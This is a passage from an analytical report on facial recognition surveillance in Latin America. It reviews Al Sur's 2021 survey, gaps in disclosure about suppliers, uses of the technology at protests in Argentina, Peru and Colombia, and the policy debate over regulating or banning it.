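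TEDIC did learn from other requests and official documents that at least 13 public bodies acknowledged having facial recognition technology, and that authorities had recorded some purchases as office or educational equipment. Part of the money came from a fund meant to bring telecommunications to poor and remote communities. TEDIC considers this a misuse of public money but cites no ruling that it was. Its full investigation, TEDIC (2025), also found poor record-keeping on stolen and missing cameras. Police records showed only 137 facial recognition alerts between 2019 and 2023, one of them in 2023. So few alerts cast doubt on the system's usefulness and make the refusal to discuss its rules harder to justify.

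### Stadium cameras in Paraguay

In October 2023, Paraguay's national sports secretariat signed a 1.73-million-dollar agreement with the company ITTI for facial recognition cameras in football stadiums. Congress authorized such cameras at stadium entrances only later, in a 2024 law on violence in sport. Two journalists uncovered the agreement through access-to-information requests, so Paraguay's transparency law could work when the police or the interior ministry did not hold the records.

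In 2019, before the agreement, the interior ministry, the police and the football association ran a pilot at a sports event. Another Paraguayan company, Asunción Comunicaciones, won a contract for it worth about 1.6 million dollars.

TEDIC's accounts differ on whether the stadiums already have the cameras. *Not with my face* describes them as installed, while the later *Con mi Cara No* says they were not yet in place in mid-2026. The authorities were then preparing to introduce them, after trouble at a match on 19 April between the country's two biggest clubs. Paraguay has had a data protection law since November 2025, but it is not expected to take effect until late 2027. If the cameras start before then, supporters could be scanned for months without its protection.

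### How secrecy affects the supplier findings

The missing records distort the picture of the market. Nine of the 38 initiatives, almost a quarter, are Chilean projects with no named supplier. Countries that disclose more have more companies on the list, and researchers can then look for scandals involving those companies. The list therefore covers Colombia's suppliers in detail, including their subcontractors and legal troubles, but omits most of Chile's. Chile's suppliers may have similar troubles, and a ranking of suppliers' home countries based on the list would be unreliable.

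Governments can also keep whole systems secret. According to Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta*, Argentina's federal police had reportedly been testing the Russian facial recognition program LUNA since 2018 and bought it in July 2024. The 2021 report does not list LUNA's maker among the suppliers. The public learned of LUNA through press coverage of protests in 2022, and the authorities have refused to disclose its technical specifications or how they bought it.

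The supplier findings in Al Sur's 2025 follow-up have similar gaps. Di Lorenzo, who co-wrote it, told Brodersen that Argentina received surveillance technology from local firms and from companies in Cuba, Japan, France and Canada. One Argentine company, which she did not name, had gained many new municipal customers. Her list does not include Russia, even though LUNA and the SRFP's software are reportedly Russian. She may have counted only the companies that signed contracts, or only systems in use.

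Ibarreche, who coordinated the follow-up, described Brazil as the region's main destination for Chinese surveillance technology. The 2021 report named no Chinese supplier for any of the six Brazilian initiatives it covered. This difference is not good evidence that Chinese companies expanded in Brazil after 2021, because the 2021 report missed most of the country's projects.

When researchers asked Brazilian authorities how many false positives their facial recognition systems had produced, most provided no information and others said it was confidential, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*. The researchers also found too little public information about the systems' costs and suppliers.

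## What the report demanded and how press and policymakers responded

Venturini and Garay end the report with four demands: transparency, democratic debate with broad participation, a serious human rights perspective, and development and dignity for everyone. They do not call for a ban or moratorium on facial recognition, or propose a law. Their demands are milder than the heading of their conclusion, where they write that facial recognition "does not protect us" and leaves people more vulnerable.

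The conclusion mentions bans and moratoria elsewhere approvingly. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had limited their sales of the technology after the 2020 protests for racial justice in the United States. Venturini and Garay write that international experts also favoured such measures, and cite a UN expert's 2019 call for a moratorium on surveillance technology. That call covered surveillance tools in general, so it only indirectly supports a halt to facial recognition.

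Venturini and Garay addressed the final paragraph to civil society because governments did not seem willing to take the problem seriously. They hoped the report would help people who were already campaigning, which may be why they did not say what a government should do.

Others have made more specific demands. Access Now campaigns for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote Al Sur's 2025 follow-up, told Brodersen that governments should prohibit facial recognition for surveillance in public spaces. *Facial Recognition in Latin America*, a policy paper from a university network called the Global Campus of Human Rights, also recommends a ban, based on weaknesses that Al Sur had found too, such as missing impact assessments and low-level rules that prevent public debate. In October 2024, Biometric Update reported a similar call from Brazilian groups.

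Derechos Digitales, the authors' own organisation, has varied its demands. In a submission on counter-terrorism, CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) called for an indefinite moratorium on adopting artificial intelligence technologies, which goes far beyond facial recognition. In November 2025, Derechos Digitales asked states for a much narrower ban, on indiscriminate mass surveillance at peaceful protests.

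### The human rights argument

Venturini and Garay argue that facial recognition cameras in public places scan everyone who passes, including children, and that most people do not know about it and cannot refuse. Anyone who objects has to find another route, so in their view the scanning restricts freedom of movement as well as privacy. They add that the state can track people's journeys and habits, store the results and try to predict what people will do.

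The first part follows from how the technology works, so it needs no survey to support it. The part about tracking depends on what data a system keeps. A camera that immediately deletes every face not on its list still scans everyone, but it does not build a record of where they went.

Venturini and Garay argue that surveillance deters protest and association, because the authorities can identify and profile people who join movements they dislike. They rely on UN reports and the region's history of authoritarian rule. Their survey includes no interviews with protesters about this, and they describe no case of police using facial recognition at a protest.

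Later research partly fills this gap. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and found that some had become more selective about which protests they joined. Journalists had limited their reporting because they feared exposing themselves or their sources. A UN study drew on testimony from 152 activists, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Such interviews show that the effect exists, but not how common it is. The Buenos Aires interviewees were also reacting to drones, social media monitoring and police violence, so nobody can say how much of their caution was due to facial recognition.

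On discrimination, Venturini and Garay write that false positives are more frequent for women, people with dark skin and trans people, citing a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. They also cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as evidence of racial bias, but it tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, not programs that match two faces. Their Latin American evidence is two mistaken identifications in Buenos Aires and the Brazilian arrest figures, which give no error rates. Rodrigues reports that CESeC has since recorded 24 facial recognition failures in Brazil between 2019 and April 2025. This confirms that mistakes recur, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches.

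Two further arguments receive less attention. The first is that police officers or other operators could use the cameras to stalk women and commit sexual violence, though Venturini and Garay give no example. The second is that when a pension or benefit depends on a facial check, people who need state support have to accept weaker data protection than everyone else. The survey partly supports the second argument, since it found ten initiatives with such checks.

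Under human rights law, a state measure that restricts a right such as privacy must meet three criteria. It must have a basis in law (legality), be needed for a legitimate purpose that less intrusive means could not achieve (necessity), and bring benefits that justify the harm (proportionality). Venturini and Garay conclude that governments in Latin America rarely respect these criteria.

Al Sur's survey is strongest on legality, because most initiatives had no specific legal basis. It is much weaker on necessity and proportionality, because the researchers' form had no questions about how many fugitives a system had found, whether crime had fallen or what else the police had tried. The near absence of impact assessments shows that governments had not demonstrated a need for the systems, but a need may still have existed.

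The report therefore contains two arguments that lead to different policies. The first is that the main problems are missing laws, secrecy and a lack of debate, which governments could correct while keeping the cameras. The second is that scanning everyone is disproportionate in itself, so it should be banned because no law or audit can make it acceptable. Venturini and Garay never choose between the two, but Martínez Elebi takes the second position. She considers facial recognition surveillance incompatible with Inter-American human rights standards because it requires the state to identify the whole population indiscriminately.

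### The case for using facial recognition

Officials who introduce these systems usually cite crime as the reason. According to Caeiro, Claudia Sheinbaum, then mayor of Mexico City and now Mexico's president, said the cameras at the city's wholesale market would improve security for its 500,000 daily visitors. The market's system is one of the 38 initiatives in Al Sur's report.

Voters share the concern about crime, which nearly half of Latin Americans considered the most pressing problem in 2017, according to polling cited by Chatham House. In Buenos Aires, Mayor Horacio Rodríguez Larreta won re-election in 2019 after promising to extend facial recognition to more neighbourhoods. Bruno Covas won in São Paulo a year later after promising drones and 4,240 new cameras. Officials can fairly say they are responding to a real problem and that voters knew what they were proposing. In Buenos Aires,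 they could also point to the arrests made with the SRFP.

Supporting action against crime does not necessarily mean supporting facial recognition, however. When Chatham House published its research in 2022, nobody had polled Argentines or Brazilians about the technology. Chatham House took the lack of protest as a sign of acceptance or at least ambivalence, but people may not have known about the cameras. In a 2019 British survey, 49% of people accepted police use of facial recognition if it brought a clear public benefit and came with safeguards, while 55% wanted the government to restrict it.

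Access Now argues that politicians and the press in Latin America often present surveillance tools uncritically as the solution to violence, and that companies profit from the pressure on governments to find a solution. In *Mass surveillance in Latin America*, its regional policy manager, Gaspar Pisanu, referred to "vague excuses around 'public security'". The phrase better describes governments that install cameras without publishing evidence that they reduce crime, though it is unfair to people who are afraid of crime.

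### Regulation or a ban

Chatham House takes a middle position. It would let police use facial recognition in public spaces only for serious crimes or life-threatening emergencies, with permission from a judge or another independent authority. It would ban routine live scanning and searches for petty offenders, which would have ruled out the SRFP as Buenos Aires ran it. Governments would also have to disclose their suppliers, publish performance data checked by outsiders, and compensate or otherwise help people who were wrongly identified. A moratorium could stop existing systems until these safeguards were in place.

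Chatham House supports this approach because governments already use the technology and some safeguards are, in its view, better than none, though it finds the case for a ban compelling. It also concedes that a moratorium may not work in fragile democracies or under governments with authoritarian tendencies.

Supporters of a ban doubt that the authorities would respect the limits. They point to Brazil's 1996 wiretapping law, which meets international standards on paper. Yet judges authorised 21,925 wiretaps at the time of the protests against the 2014 World Cup. The number alone does not show that the wiretaps were unjustified or targeted protesters. Buenos Aires is a better example because its legislature required an oversight commission for the SRFP and then failed to set it up.

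European Digital Rights, an association of civil rights groups, objects on different grounds, arguing that better accuracy would not restore people's anonymity and that strict rules could make some mass surveillance seem normal. The International Bar Association's 2023 article *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America* shows how hard this objection is to reject. It calls for regulation before any deployment but questions whether police use can be compatible with data protection principles such as proportionality.

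Martínez Elebi responds to officials that the police have less intrusive ways of finding fugitives, including targeted investigation, measures ordered by a judge and ordinary cameras without automatic identification. Mass scanning fails the necessity test if these methods work about as well. But she gives no figures comparing them, and police who have only a photograph and no address might well find someone faster with facial recognition. The governments have not shown that their systems do better than ordinary police work either, and they are the ones who have to justify restricting people's rights.

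She and Chatham House both reject the routine scanning of crowds, but they disagree about whether a judge should ever be able to authorise a scan, for example to find a kidnapper.

### Press and academic coverage

Biometric Update covered the report in February 2022 and credited IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, with finding it. Its article repeats the main findings on legal basis and audits but contains two mistakes. It describes a Chilean system as the only one with public consultation, although Venturini and Garay also mention letters organisations sent to the Buenos Aires legislature. It also presents the report's ending as a call for action by governments and companies, but the passage it quotes is a call for civil society to act against governments.

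In the headline of its interview about the 2025 follow-up, *Clarín* said that provinces were adopting systems like the one the courts had "prohibited" in Buenos Aires, although the courts had only suspended it. Al Sur had named public debate as its aim in 2021, but Camila Di Lorenzo, who helped write the follow-up, said in the interview that Argentina was far from having a political debate about such technology in public spaces.

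Academic attention began with García Veiga's catalogue summary. In *Techno-authoritarian imaginaries in Latin America*, Machado (2025) studied the campaigns against facial recognition and found that civil society groups in the region project "techno-authoritarian imaginaries", meaning shared ideas of how technology and authoritarian power go together. Venturini and Garay's closing pages fit this description because they warn of technology-assisted authoritarianism.

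### The response of governments and international bodies

None of the nine governments is known to have replied to the 2021 report, and no court ruling or bill is known to cite it. The rulings against the SRFP and the São Paulo metro systems came from lawsuits that began before the report appeared, so they are not evidence of its influence.

The report most clearly reached an official body through Derechos Digitales. On 7 November 2025, Camacho Gutiérrez cited both Al Sur reports in a submission to Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, to argue that facial recognition in the region is poorly regulated and is not subject to public consultation. Her recommendations are much more concrete than the 2021 demands. She called on states to publish impact assessments and tell the public when surveillance technology has led to a prosecution of protesters. She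 also called on companies to disclose the price, purpose and length of their contracts, and to refuse to sell to states without adequate human rights laws.

Romero's report came out on 21 April 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*. She presented it to the UN Human Rights Council on 23 June (Ghosh, 2026, *On the State’s Radar*). The submission gave her Al Sur's findings, but that does not show they shaped her conclusions.

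In September 2025, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights published a report on digital surveillance by its special rapporteur for freedom of expression. In its announcement, the commission described the growing normalisation of surveillance in public life. The rapporteur called digital surveillance technologies a "systemic threat to human rights", in a passage quoted by EFF. According to Balla's *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape*, Derechos Digitales had given the rapporteur evidence about facial recognition cameras and drones at Madonna's free concert in Rio de Janeiro in 2024.

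UN experts called for a moratorium both before and after Al Sur's report. Ní Aoláin (2023), then the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, echoed the High Commissioner for Human Rights in calling for a moratorium on transfers of surveillance technology.

### Facial recognition at protests

In November 2022, Chatham House wrote that Latin America had not yet seen major attempts to abuse facial recognition. But that March, Argentina's federal police had reportedly used the Russian program LUNA on protesters after some people threw stones at the Congress building during a demonstration against an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. Investigators compared images from cameras and the press with the RENAPER registry. The news site Infobae published a page from the case file on which the software gave a 99.19% probability that two images showed the same person.

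Unlike the SRFP, which scans live, the police used LUNA here to investigate a particular offence after it had happened, so a ban limited to live scanning would not cover this use. Searching the whole registry would still carry a high risk of error. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search of 45 million faces would wrongly match about 45 people. The 99.19% in the case file therefore cannot be read as the chance that the police had the right person, and they would need other evidence.

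LUNA came up again after a pensioners' protest on 12 March 2025 ended in clashes with the police. Camacho Gutiérrez writes that the security ministry reportedly ordered the detention of at least 29 people identified using the program, but the headline of the article she cites says the ministry requested the detention of 28. What happened to them in court is not publicly known.

In his first speech after taking office in 2023, President Javier Milei had already threatened to use facial recognition to identify protesters who received state benefits and stop their payments. His slogan was "el que corta no cobra" (whoever blocks the road does not get paid). In March 2025 a court provisionally prohibited the government from withdrawing benefits for this reason. There are no public figures on how many people had lost them. The threat could deter poor people from protesting even if no camera ever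 identified them.

The Argentine government has since gained more ways to use facial recognition. Amnesty International found that the security ministry spent at least 1.2 million dollars on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025, including a licence for Clearview AI, an American program that searches a vast collection of photographs taken from the internet. The government also adopted a protocol for using facial recognition on recorded images. It made most of its security reforms by decree or resolution, without debate in Congress.

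In September 2025, Peru's national police announced that they would use facial recognition at youth-led protests in Lima on the 27th and 28th. They planned to connect it to street cameras and drones, compare faces with lists of wanted people and identify anyone who disturbed public order. There was no public consultation, and it is not known whether the system led to any prosecutions.

Police may announce facial recognition that does not work or that they never use. In November 2019, Colombian police said that a helicopter with facial recognition would watch protests in Bogotá. Press reports claimed that its cameras could make out facial features from more than 15 kilometres away. When civil society groups later asked for details, prosecutors replied that the system had not identified any protesters, and the police said that it was still being tested. Dejusticia, a Colombian legal research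 organisation, concluded that the announcement was meant to discourage people from protesting. That motive is hard to prove, but an announcement can frighten people just as much if it is false. Derechos Digitales therefore wants states to stop announcing invasive technology before peaceful protests.

As of late 2026, none of the nine countries in the 2021 survey is known to have adopted a national ban or moratorium on facial recognition. Brazil now requires facial recognition for entry to football stadiums that hold 20,000 people or more, Balla reports. The country's data protection authority has investigated 23 clubs over irregularities. In 2025, Chile's transport ministry announced a pilot that would let passengers who signed up pay with their faces. Derechos Digitales called for it to be stopped because the country's new data protection law would not take effect until the end of 2026.
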